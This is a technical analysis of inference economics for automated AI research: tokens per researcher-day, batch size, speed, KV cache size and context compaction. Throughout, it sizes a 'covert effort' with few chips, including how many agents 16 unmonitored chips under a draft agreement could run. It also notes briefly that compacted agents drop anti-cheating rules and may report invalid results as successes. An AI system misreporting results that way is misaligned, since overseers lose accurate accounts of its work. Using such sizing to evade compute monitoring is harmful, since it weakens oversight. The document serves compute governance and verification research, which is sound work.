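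The main score is a compute multiplier. A model with a multiplier of 2 needs half as many hours of experiments as the expert to reach the same result. The model's tokens do not count against the 40 hours, so its thinking is limited only by the cap of 120 hours of real time.

Anthropic's Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. The multiplier rose to 2.11 when the model had to keep thinking during an experiment until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the experiment had ended. In this extra thinking, the model often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. It also searched the literature more widely.

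More thinking reduced the number of experiments the model needed, so an operator short of chips for experiments could use more tokens to run fewer of them. The size of the saving is uncertain. In a direct comparison on six tasks, forced thinking improved the multiplier by a factor of 1.38 over maximum effort, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. Forced thinking also raised the total cost by 53%.

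Final results improved less than efficiency did. On a scale where the expert's final score is 1, Opus 5.0 reached 0.92 at low effort and 1.29 with forced thinking. The newer Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.30 at maximum effort. This was statistically indistinguishable from Opus 5.0 with forced thinking, which cost 42% more to run. A better model can therefore do the same research for less money, so an estimate of tokens per researcher-day goes out of date when a new model appears.

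TasteVal also offers a rough check on the numbers above. Opus 5.0 proposed about 23 experiments per run under forced thinking. If it generated 200,000 tokens per experiment, it generated about 4.6 million per run. The human experts worked a median of 67 hours per attempt, so this comes to about 550,000 tokens for each eight hours of expert work, not counting the second agent's tokens for coding.

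AISI varied the budget over a much wider range. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task improved software engineering performance by about 25%. About 8% of the tasks in its suite of narrow cybersecurity problems needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million.

With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best recent models had an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. The budget per hour of human work therefore rose from 1.25 million tokens to 3.6 million. An operator who wants agents to handle long tasks reliably, with nobody to divide the work into smaller pieces, should expect to use more tokens for each hour of labor.

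Extra tokens help most when agents can check their own work, such as by running code. By contrast, on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AI research includes some work that agents can check and some that they can't. While an agent waits for the result of a large experiment, thinking longer gives it no new evidence.

TasteVal mostly resembles the easier kind, because its tasks quickly return a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Real research seldom provides a clear score, so the gains from extra thinking could be smaller there.

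### Need or free spending

If OpenAI's researchers use 40 times as many dollars' worth of tokens as they did in March, their research might need that many tokens, or they might use them because nothing stops them.

There is good evidence that agents do more work than before. Researchers now give them longer and higher-level tasks, and OpenAI reports more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, which suggests that agents do work people used to do. Users outside the company also ask for more. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who sent at least one request that would take a person eight or more hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025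 to 25.6% in May 2026.

Long tasks probably also take more tokens per hour of labor, if AISI's cybersecurity results apply to research. If so, a covert effort would need at least as many tokens per researcher as OpenAI uses, and possibly more, because it would have fewer people to break up the tasks and correct mistakes.

Another reading is that much of the use is discretionary. OpenAI doesn't limit how much AI its staff may use, and Johnston and colleagues describe extra use there as cheap. In June 2026 the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens a month as in November 2025, but the median legal employee also generated 13 times as many, and every job function had at least a tenfold increase. Growth that broad probably reflects the move from chatbots to agents more than anything specific to AI research.

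Even companies that pay full price can let agents run up costs on minor work. Pike's *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* describes a startup whose agents handled merge conflicts, outdated dependencies and other maintenance. The team got faster but hadn't planned to spend $10,000 a week. OpenAI covered the bill for Steinberger's agents, which reviewed code, removed duplicate reports and attended meetings.

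Careless engineering can also raise a bill without producing any more research. In preliminary tests, Jaffe and Sherburn made a small change that let their agent reuse cached text more often, which cut the API cost of the model under test about fivefold without affecting its performance. Fast Mode made Steinberger's bill more than four times as large for the same number of tokens. A company can double the dollar value of its use by choosing another model. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 matches Fable 5, another Anthropic model, on many tasks at half the cost.

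At list prices, the heaviest use would probably not pay for itself unless agents were already extremely productive. Jaffe and Sherburn use a wage of $119 an hour for their experts, so eight hours of work costs $952. The median researcher's agents cost less than that, but at the 90th percentile they cost more than seven times as much. To justify the list price, the agents would have to add as much work as seven experts for each of those researchers. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, so its researchers may be right to use tokens for work that would not be worth $7,000 to a customer.

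The growth rate is only weak evidence for either reading. In March the median researcher hardly used agents, so much of the 40-fold rise reflects people starting to use them. If a researcher gives an agent twice as much work and uses twice as many tokens, the number of tokens per researcher-day of work stays the same. The monthly doubling therefore should not go into the master formula as growth in the tokens that research requires.

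A covert effort with few chips would have strong reasons to use fewer tokens. It could cache carefully, reserve long reasoning for difficult decisions and skip the chores that agents do at OpenAI because tokens are plentiful. OpenAI's 3.9 million output tokens per researcher-equivalent is therefore plausible for a well-supplied lab but probably high for a frugal operator with an equally good model. A working range of 500,000 to 8 million output tokens covers most of the evidence, from RE-Bench at the low end to the harder METR tasks at the high end. The geometric mean of those two limits is 2 million. With the developers' token mix, 2 million output tokens would come with about 43 million tokens of new input and 810 million of cached input.

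## Batch size, latency and the speed of a single agent

An agent writing 2 million tokens, the middle of the working range for a researcher-day, needs 11 hours at 50 tokens per second and 45 minutes at 750. Operators can buy either speed today, but the faster one takes much more hardware per token. The number of tokens per chip-second in the master formula therefore depends partly on the speed the operator chooses.

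### The arithmetic limit and the memory limit

At two operations per active parameter, a server that can do C operations per second can process at most:

tokens per second = C ÷ (2 × active parameters)

Each decode step also requires a reading of the parameters, or weights, and gives every agent in the batch one token. With memory bandwidth B, the server can therefore write at most:

tokens per second = batch size × B ÷ bytes of weights read

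Chips can read and calculate at the same time. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, therefore takes the time for a step to be the longer of the two:

time per step = max(bytes of weights read ÷ B, 2 × active parameters × batch size ÷ C)

With a small batch, a server takes longer to read from memory than to calculate, so its arithmetic units are idle part of the time. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, the server can then run another agent without slowing the others. Once calculating takes as long as reading, each further agent slows the others and the server's total output stays the same. An operator should put any agents beyond that point on another server.

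In prefill, one long document works like a large batch, so the server usually reaches its arithmetic limit even when serving only one agent.

### One server with eight chips

The H200 is a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Nvidia lists 141 gigabytes of memory and 4.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for each chip, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes and 38.4 terabytes per second. The listed arithmetic speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second per chip applies only to models with zeros in a pattern that the chip can skip. The speed for ordinary models is half that, which gives the server about 15.8 quadrillion operations per second. An H100 has the same arithmetic speed, so the server counts as eight H100-equivalents.

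Suppose the server runs an open-weight model of the same shape as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 671 gigabytes. They fit on eight H200s but not on eight H100s, which have only 640 gigabytes of memory in total.

Each token takes 74 billion operations, so the arithmetic limit is about 214,000 tokens per second. Reading all the weights takes 17.5 milliseconds, which allows 57 steps per second. A lone agent needs only the 37 gigabytes of weights active for its next token. The server can read those in just under a millisecond, so the agent could in principle get about 1,040 tokens per second.

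Different agents' tokens use different weights, so as the batch grows, the server soon has to read nearly all the weights at every step. The table leaves out the agents' contexts and all communication between chips. The rows for small batches use Erdil's assumption that each token uses a random set of weights.

| Agents in the batch | Weights read per step | Tokens per second for each agent | Tokens per second for the server |
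|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 GB | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| 8 | 163 GB | 235 | 1,900 |
| 32 | 434 GB | 88 | 2,800 |
| 128 | 660 GB | 58 | 7,400 |
| 1,024 | 671 GB | 57 | 59,000 |
| 3,740 | 671 GB | 57 | 214,000 |
| 7,480 | 671 GB | 29 | 214,000 |

In the table, going from 1 agent to 128 cuts each agent's speed by 94% and raises the server's output only sevenfold. Going from 128 to 3,740 multiplies output by another 29 and barely slows the agents. Real batches stay far below 3,740 because the KV cache also takes up memory and reading time. Still, a server with few agents wastes most of its capacity, and with 128 agents this one uses only 3.5% of its arithmetic speed.

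A very small covert effort would get fast agents even if it didn't need the speed. It has to own all eight chips to hold the model's weights, and if only eight agents share them, each could write several times faster than an agent in a large batch. The server would write a quarter as many tokens in total as it could with 128 agents.

Prefill on the same server must process about 3,740 tokens at once before arithmetic becomes the limit. A 10,000-token experiment log takes 47 milliseconds of calculation, well over the 17.5 milliseconds needed to read the weights. The 300 tokens of results that the hypothetical agent received after each action would take only 1.4 milliseconds, so the server would have to combine the new input of about a dozen such agents to use its arithmetic units fully.

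Agents read so much that prefill can take more of the server's time than decode. Erdil expects prefill to reach at least half of peak arithmetic speed. At half of peak, the server would take 6.7 minutes to process the 43 million new input tokens that accompany 2 million output tokens. Generating the output would take 4.5 minutes with 128 agents, again ignoring the time that context adds.

### What communication takes away

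When eight chips share a model and each holds a slice of every layer, they have to exchange and combine their partial results before the next calculation can start. Erdil counts about four such exchanges per layer. By Erdil's formula, each takes about 9 microseconds, plus 4 microseconds to launch the next calculation. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so these delays add up to 3.2 milliseconds per token, more than three times as long as it takes to read the weights for a lone agent.

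Erdil also assumes that chips sustain only 75% of their listed memory bandwidth. With both corrections, the lone agent's speed falls from 1,040 to about 225 tokens per second, and the speed in a large batch falls from 57 to 38.

Measured speeds are similar. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with the same numbers of parameters. H200 servers gave each user between 30 and 90 tokens per second, depending on the batch size. An agent on this hardware could therefore realistically run at 50 tokens per second, but not at 1,000.

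Communication limits speed even more when a model spans several servers, because the links between servers are slower than those inside them. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, calculated the limit for DeepSeek's model. Most of its layers have 256 experts, which are separate blocks of weights, and every token goes to eight of them plus one that all tokens share. If each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, sending the data to the experts and back takes 121 microseconds per layer over InfiniBand, a common type of link between servers. To keep the chips busy, DeepSeek alternates between two half-batches, so a layer takes 242 microseconds and all 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds. Each agent therefore gets at most 67 tokens per second, even if calculation takes no time.

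Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 newer chips, has internal links 18 times as fast. Zhao and colleagues calculate a limit of about 1,200 tokens per second for such links, but they did not test it.

### Ways to make an agent faster

Spreading a model over more chips gives each chip fewer weights to read, but it also lengthens the exchanges. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, the time per token on N chips is:

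time per token = R ÷ N + 2L × (√N − 1)

R is the time one chip would need to read all the weights, and L is the delay of a single message multiplied by the number of exchanges per token. The time per token is shortest when the number of chips is N = (R ÷ L)^(2/3). For Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters of two bytes each, R is 42 milliseconds on an H100 and L is 0.32 milliseconds. The agent is therefore fastest on 26 chips, at 234 tokens per second, and adding more chips slows it down. The reading speed of a single chip would allow 24 tokens per second, so 26 times as many chips make the agent about ten times as fast.

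Spreading the model over more chips also helps when the population of agents is large. Eight separate servers with eight chips each would each hold a full copy of the weights and read it at every step. If the 64 chips share one copy, each chip holds 4 of the 256 experts in a layer instead of 32. This leaves more memory for the agents' contexts, and each read of an expert's weights serves eight times as many tokens. DeepSeek went further and ran decode on groups of 320 chips, with one expert on each chip.

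Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens per second per user, each chip in a GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a similar chip in an eight-chip server. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage had nearly vanished, because batches were so small that a single server could handle them. Small efforts may therefore need more chips per agent than large ones, even with the same model and software.

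The speed an operator wants also changes how older chips compare with newer ones. In the same benchmarks, the GB200's generation of chips produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100's at 40 tokens per second, and up to 65 times as many at 116 tokens per second. Some of the gain came from storing weights in four bits instead of eight. Counting in H100-equivalents leaves out most of this difference, and the error is largest for fast agents.

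Speculative decoding produces several tokens from one reading of the large model's weights. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in a single step, much as it would process input. A rule for accepting and rejecting the drafts ensures that each token has the same probability as if the large model had written it alone. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability *a* and the draft has *g* tokens, a step produces on average:

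tokens per step = (1 − a^g) ÷ (1 − a)

Erdil typically found acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. At a rate of 0.8, a four-token draft produces about three tokens per step. If drafting one token takes a tenth as long as a step of the large model, drafting all four adds 40% to the time per step, and the agent runs about 2.1 times as fast.

DeepSeek-V3 has a built-in module that predicts one token further ahead, so it does not need a separate small model. Zhao and colleagues report that the main model accepts 80% to 90% of these predictions, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. The technique also saves hardware. Patel and colleagues found that it cut the cost of a million tokens from $2.35 to $0.11 on one type of rack at 150 tokens per second per user. The gain is smaller in large batches, where checking the predictions uses computing capacity that other agents need.

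Another improvement is to run prefill and decode on different chips. If they share a server, prefill for each new document interrupts the agents that are writing. DeepSeek used groups of 32 chips for prefill and separate groups of 320 for decode, so the smallest complete installation of this design has 352 chips. Patel and colleagues found that separation raised output per chip on Nvidia hardware at almost every speed. An operator can also divide the chips to suit the work, with more for prefill if agents read many new files and more for decode if most of their input is already in the cache. However, the prefill chips must send the KV cache across the network, about 500 megabytes for 8,192 tokens of input.

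Some chips avoid much of the reading delay by keeping weights in on-chip memory. Cerebras makes processors the size of a silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of this memory. It spreads a model's layers over several wafers and passes tokens from one to the next (Er, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, 2026). The 671-gigabyte model in the example would need 16 wafers for its weights alone. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced speeds of up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times as fast as the standard service. That implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second.

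Faster memory alone increases token speed less than proportionally. Erdil estimates that doubling memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by 20% or less when contexts are short. Groq's chips had 24 times the memory bandwidth of an Nvidia H100, but in 2024 they were generally only two to three times as fast as the best service on Nvidia chips.

A fast service doesn't require unusual hardware either. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that OpenAI runs the newer GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's Blackwell chips at up to eight times its standard speed. Companies are also combining the two kinds of chip. *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a cloud service that assigns each phase of inference to the chip that suits it best and aims for up to 3,000 tokens per second.

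### The price of speed

Prices are a poor guide to how much hardware a faster agent needs. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed, and the software company Appwrite puts the price at twice the standard rate. Anthropic charged roughly 6 to 12 times as much for a similar speedup of Opus 4.6, according to Patel and colleagues.

Benchmarks on a single type of chip are more informative, because differences in cost then reflect differences in chip time. For DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's B200, Patel and colleagues put the cost of a million output tokens at $0.56 if each user gets 50 tokens per second and at about $4 if each gets 125. An agent that writes 2.5 times as fast therefore uses about seven times as much chip time per token. In this range, cost per token rises roughly with the square of speed.

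Each fast agent also uses tokens 2.5 times as quickly, so it occupies about 17.5 times as much hardware while it runs. The same chips could support 350 agents at 50 tokens per second but only 20 at 125 tokens per second.

### When a faster agent is worth more than several slow ones

Suppose an agent must take 1,000 actions in sequence, each of which depends on the result of the one before. At 2,000 tokens per action, it writes 2 million tokens in total, which takes a slow agent 11.1 hours and a fast one 4.4 hours. The other 349 slow agents cannot shorten this time, because each action has to wait for the previous one to finish. If all that matters is how soon the chain finishes, the fast agent is worth its extra hardware.

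The advantage shrinks if the agent has to wait for its programs to run. With 30 seconds of waiting per action, the chain takes 19.4 hours at the slow speed and 12.8 hours at the fast one, a speedup of only 1.5 times. Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show the same effect. The Cerebras service generates tokens up to 14 times as fast as the standard one, but Er reports that it completed the professional tasks in the GDPval benchmark only 5.6 times as fast. If the full 14-fold speedup applied throughout, about 12% of the original time must have been spent on something other than generating tokens.

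Suppose the operator has 350 independent ideas, each of which takes one agent 2 million tokens to investigate. The slow agents investigate all of them at once and finish in 11.1 hours. The 20 fast agents need 18 rounds, which take 80 hours. The slow agents are therefore far better, unless the first 20 results from the fast agents, which arrive after 4.4 hours, show that the remaining ideas are not worth pursuing.

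Cerebras also timed its service on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. GPT-5.6 Sol took 11 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at its ordinary speed, took 78. Because the questions don't depend on one another, seven times as many copies of Claude Fable 5 could have finished in about the same time.

Most research lies between the chain and the list. The earlier model of diminishing returns, in which N copies provide N^λ units of effective labor, gives a rough break-even point. Suppose the population's output is its speed multiplied by N^λ, and the cost per token rises with speed to the power k. Making the agents *s* times as fast on the same hardware then changes output by a factor of:

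s^(1 − λ × (1 + k))

Making agents faster raises the population's output only if λ is below 1 ÷ (1 + k). With the B200 figures, k is about 2.1 and the threshold is about 0.32. Replacing 350 slow agents with 20 fast ones would cut the population's output by 40% at λ = 0.5 and by 75% at λ = 0.8. Large populations of slow agents therefore produce more unless copies get in each other's way far more than either value of λ implies.

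The result depends on how steeply the cost per token rises with speed. When speculative decoding makes agents faster without raising the cost per token, k is zero and the extra speed is worthwhile at any λ below 1. An operator should make these speedups first, then add agents to each batch only while the drop in cost per token makes up for the lost speed.

Customers of AI services seem to value speed more than this calculation suggests. To fit 2024 prices and speeds, Erdil had to assume that the value of a token rises with roughly the cube of the speed at which it is generated, so that customers would pay eight times as much per token for twice the speed. Many of those customers were probably people waiting for an answer, and speed matters less for an agent that runs unattended overnight.

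Experiments often take longer than thinking. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, about 23 experiments shared 40 hours on one H100, an average of at most 1.7 hours each. At 50 tokens per second, the model could write the required 200,000 tokens of extra thought in 67 minutes. A faster agent would usually have finished thinking sooner and then waited longer for the result.

The opposite happens when expensive hardware has to wait for the agent. Patel and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses a $3.3 million rack. If the agent takes 2.5 times as long, the operator needs 2.5 times as many racks to get the same work done, which costs about $5 million more. A covert effort with few chips for experiments could face the same problem on a smaller scale. It could avoid much of the loss by running another agent's experiment while the first agent thinks, if it had enough independent work.

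Er suggests that researchers use the fast service for the few problems that matter most and the standard one for tasks that can run in parallel. A covert effort could do the same. If fast agents wrote 5% of its tokens at seven times the usual hardware per token, it would need 30% more decode hardware. Running every agent at that speed would require seven times the original amount.

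## Context length and the memory each agent occupies

The batches in the previous section consisted of agents with no context, but every working agent has some. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11.7 million requests to a platform for general-purpose agents. The median request had about 70,000 input tokens, and a tenth had more than 229,000. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and found that the median request reused about 119,000 tokens of earlier context. The server has to store results for all of those tokens, and with many models it runs out of memory long before it reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed.

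### What the KV cache stores

A language model generates each token using the tokens before it, through a process called attention. In every layer, the model computes a key and a value for each token. The key determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value is the information it contributes to them. Keys and values don't change once computed, so the server stores them in the KV (key-value) cache.

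Each layer looks back in several ways at once, using parallel units called heads. In standard attention, one token adds this much to the cache:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is for one key and one value, and the head dimension is how many numbers each contains. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, each token takes 516,096 bytes, or about 516 KB, compared with about four bytes as plain text.

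For each token, DeepSeek-V3 stores one compressed vector of 512 numbers per layer in place of separate keys and values for each head, plus 64 numbers that carry the token's position. With 61 layers and 2 bytes per number, that comes to 61 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 70,272 bytes, as Zhao and colleagues report. At 100,000 tokens, an agent's context occupies 52 GB on Llama 3.1 405B and 7 GB on DeepSeek-V3.

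### How many agents fit on one server

The server with eight H200 chips has 1,128 GB of memory, of which DeepSeek-V3's weights fill 671 GB. The remaining 457 GB can hold the caches of 65 agents with 100,000 tokens each. The server reads the weights and the caches at every step, which takes 29 milliseconds when the memory is full, compared with 17.5 milliseconds for the weights alone.

| Context per agent | Cache per agent | Agents that fit | Time per step | Tokens per second for each agent | Tokens per second for the server |
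|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 1.4 GB | 325 | 29 ms | 34 | 11,000 |
| 100,000 tokens | 7.0 GB | 65 | 29 ms | 34 | 2,200 |
| 1 million tokens | 70 GB | 6 | 14 ms | 70 | 420 |

The first two rows count all the weights. If each token uses a random set of them, as before, six agents use only about 130 GB per step, so their steps are shorter.

Increasing the context from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens cuts both the number of agents a server can hold and its total output by a factor of five. Each agent runs at the same speed, because the server reads a full memory in both cases. Real servers hold somewhat fewer agents than the table shows, because the software also needs working space. If that takes a tenth of the memory, 48 agents fit instead of 65.

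At 65 agents per server, 1,000 agents need 16 servers, or 128 chips. Larger installations can fit more agents per chip by sharing one copy of the weights. If 64 chips do this, 8,353 GB remains for caches, enough for almost 1,200 agents. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave 16 chips unmonitored. Those chips could hold 130 agents as two separate servers, or 225 with one shared copy of the weights.

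The choice of model affects the number of chips needed more than the layout does. Llama 3.1 405B has fewer parameters than DeepSeek-V3, and storing them at one byte each would leave 723 GB free on the same server. Only 14 agents would fit in that space, so 1,000 agents would need 576 chips.

### Designs that shrink the cache

Developers have found several ways to reduce the cache, most of which they have to build into the model during training.

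Llama shrinks its cache with grouped attention. It has 128 heads that look back at earlier tokens, and each group of 16 shares one set of keys and values. This makes the cache 16 times smaller, but heads in a group can no longer store different information about the text. DeepSeek-V3 instead stores a compressed vector, a method known as latent attention. This saves more memory but needs extra arithmetic at every step to use the vector.

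Another method limits how many past tokens most layers can use. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a model for mathematics and web search, 27 of 32 layers keep only the last 128 tokens, so the cache grows by 20 kilobytes per token instead of 128. Zhao and colleagues warn that this limit weakens reasoning over long contexts, so the other five layers keep all tokens to reduce this effect.

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size state. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one version. For each new token, the layer retrieves what its state associates with the token's key, compares that with the new value and writes the difference into the state, while older information fades. A fixed-size state can't preserve every detail of a million tokens, so developers combine these layers with ordinary attention layers. In the open-weight model Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use linear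 attention.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that Kimi K3 needs about 24 GiB of memory at a million tokens, while a conventional model of the same size would need 2.5 TiB, or 107 times as much. The estimate assumes that the 24 layers without linear attention use latent attention like DeepSeek's. The linear layers alone reduce memory by a factor of only about four, and the rest of the reduction comes from the assumed compression. Below about 8,000 tokens, the fixed state takes up more memory than the part that grows with context.

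Sparse attention reduces reading and arithmetic, but not the memory that the cache occupies. The model selects a small part of the cache at each step, but it may select a different part at the next, so the server still has to store all of it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) therefore combines sparse attention with compression along the text. Some layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and select up to 1,024 of these entries, while others merge every 128 tokens and read all the entries. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, and V4 models need about 2% as much as a common form of grouped attention would.

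The smallest published cache belongs to an open-weight model that DeepSeek released in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives its size as 890 bytes per token, which follows from the model's settings. Only 4 of the model's 40 layers produce a long-range cache, which later layers reuse. Each cache entry takes 356 bytes and contains 512 four-bit numbers, scaling factors, and a short index that helps the model find the entry. Three of the four layers store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one per token, which adds up to 2.5 entries, or 890 bytes, per token.

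| Model | Cache per token | Cache at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 52 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7.0 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66 KB | 6.6 GB |
| Kimi K3 (estimate) | 25 KB | 2.7 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.9 KB | 0.09 GB |

*Minima-KV* (2026) gives the figure for Qwen3.6-27B, excluding the fixed state of the model's linear layers. A model with 27 billion parameters can need nearly as much cache per token as one with 671 billion.

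DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network, which at one byte each would leave 576 GB free on the eight H200s. Its lookup tables, which LMSYS (2026) puts at 189 GiB, can be stored in the server's ordinary memory. Each agent also needs about 3 MB for its most recent tokens, so roughly 6,000 agents with 100,000 tokens each would fit, or about 645 with a million tokens each. With 6,000 agents, the server would be close to its arithmetic limit, and memory would no longer be what limits the number of agents.

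It is unclear how much these savings reduce quality. DeepSeek reports only marginal losses from storing the cache in four bits, and V4.1-Flash matches much larger models on many agent benchmarks. But it trails the largest models on scientific agent tasks that require expert knowledge, which are the kind a research agent would do. DeepSeek changed the training data and much of the architecture at the same time, so the benchmark scores don't show whether the small cache contributed to the gap. An operator who copies someone else's finished model also has to accept its cache design, and a covert operator might have to choose between the most capable model it can get and one that needs less memory.

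### Savings that don't require a new model

Storing the cache in 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size for any model, to about 35 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3. The example server then has room for 130 agents with 100,000 tokens each, and its output doubles to 4,400 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues describe the effect of such rounding on quality as minimal.

Operators can also save arithmetic within one agent's work by reusing cached text. In the traces from Zheng and colleagues, the median request took 98.1% of its input from the cache. In the developers' use that Zhu and colleagues recorded, 95.7% of all input tokens came from the cache. Even so, cache misses made servers reprocess 3.8 times as many tokens as were new. Most misses happened when the provider had deleted the cache while a person was reading or typing. An automated research program would have fewer of those pauses, but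 its agents would have to wait for experiments.

Reuse saves memory too when many agents start from the same text. Suppose 40,000 of each agent's 100,000 tokens are shared instructions and code. The server stores that part once, in 2.8 GB, and each agent needs only 4.2 GB more, so 107 agents fit instead of 65. The texts must match from the first token, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. One changed word near the start makes the cache after it unusable, so an operator should put the shared material first and each agent's own task last.

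### Summarizing old context

The remedy that works on every model is compaction, in which the agent replaces its history with a summary once its context reaches a set length. The example server can hold 17 agents if each has a context of 380,000 tokens, or 40 if compaction limits each context to 160,000.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) compared limits in that range on tasks close to AI research. In PaperBench, agents reproduce the results of machine learning papers, and in PostTrainBench they improve a small language model using one H100 for up to 10 hours. The limit made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent summaries, scoring 0.38 on PaperBench with a limit of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with 260,000 or more. The PaperBench results come from only three papers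 with two runs per setting, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion.

In a much harsher test, Chen, Chen and colleagues (*CompAct-Bench*, 2026) collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted the agent partway, had one of 12 models summarize the history to about 10% of its length, and let the agent continue. Success fell to 56.7% on average and to 68.5% with the best summarizer, Claude Opus 5.

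This test exaggerates the loss a real operator would see, for two reasons. The coding histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens at the point of interruption, so their summaries had to fit in a few hundred tokens. The agent could also take no more actions than it had needed the first time, so any repeated work counted against it.

The average combines opposite trends for different kinds of task. When the interruption came three quarters of the way through a task instead of a quarter, success fell from 53% to 35% on web searches but rose from 64% to 86% on coding tasks. Code that an agent has written remains on disk, where it can be reread, but what the agent has learned from a search exists only in its context. At the last interruption point, coding agents succeeded 72% of the time even without a summary.

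Programs, logs and trained models survive when a research agent's context is summarized, but the reasons for rejecting an idea may not. Chen and colleagues found that some summaries presented tentative evidence as settled conclusions, and agents then tended to stop too early. Instructions are also easy to lose. In one benchmark that Salle and colleagues used, the task came with three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one on average, and by the tenth about two were gone. An agent that has lost the instructions for an experiment could report an invalid result as a success.

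Summarizing inevitably loses some information, and if two different histories produce the same summary, no later step can recover what distinguished them (*KVMem*, 2026). Salle and colleagues found that saving the full history to a file, which should solve this, didn't raise scores for any model they tested. Training seems to help more. In *CompactionRL* (2026), models that practiced writing summaries as part of their tasks learned to write longer, more detailed ones, and did best on the tasks that required summarizing.

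According to *Slipstream* (2026), models also get worse as their context grows, so agent software commonly summarizes the context well before it is full. A limit of about 100,000 to 200,000 tokens therefore looks reasonable for a covert effort with a capable model, provided its agents keep their rules and the reasons for their decisions in files.

### An agent that waits for a training run

When an agent with 100,000 tokens of context waits six hours for a training run, the server can keep the agent's 7 GB cache on the chips, move it to cheaper memory, or delete it and recompute it later. Most of the literature concerns waits of a few seconds, but *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (Choi and Joshi, 2026) studies agents that wait minutes or hours for a person's approval.

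In a test on four H100s, the server completed active requests at a 41% lower rate when it had to keep the caches of 72 waiting agents, which filled most of the cache space. When it deleted them, a returning agent waited about 0.7 seconds for its first token, compared with 0.07 seconds when its cache was kept. That delay is trivial after a six-hour wait, so the useful comparison is how much server time each option takes up.

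Choi and Joshi count an idle cache as using server time in proportion to its share of the cache space. In the example, that share is one sixty-fifth, so a six-hour wait uses the equivalent of about 330 seconds of the whole server's time. Recomputing 100,000 tokens takes about 4 seconds at half of peak arithmetic speed. Just under a second of that is spent on computation with the model's parameters, and the rest on comparing each token with all the earlier ones. Keeping the cache on the chips therefore uses less server time than recomputing it only if the wait is shorter than about four minutes.

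Moving the 7 GB between a chip and the server's ordinary memory takes even less chip time. At 50 GB per second, a plausible rate for that link, the transfer takes 0.14 seconds, and the chips can serve other agents during it. Choi and Joshi found that a move was worthwhile when the wait lasted about one second or more.

The difficulty is that a server's ordinary memory may be too small for all the waiting agents' caches. *Idleness is Relative* (2026) describes a typical server with eight H100s as having 1 TB of ordinary memory, which would hold 142 of these caches. If every agent works for one hour and then waits for six, a server with 65 active agents has another 390 waiting, and their caches take up 2.7 TB. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *EfficientAgent* that a store too small for all the agents can help less than expected, because the server works through the other agents' contexts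 while one waits and may delete that agent's cache before it returns. With enough memory for the whole population, their coding agents recomputed 93% fewer tokens and finished 39% sooner.

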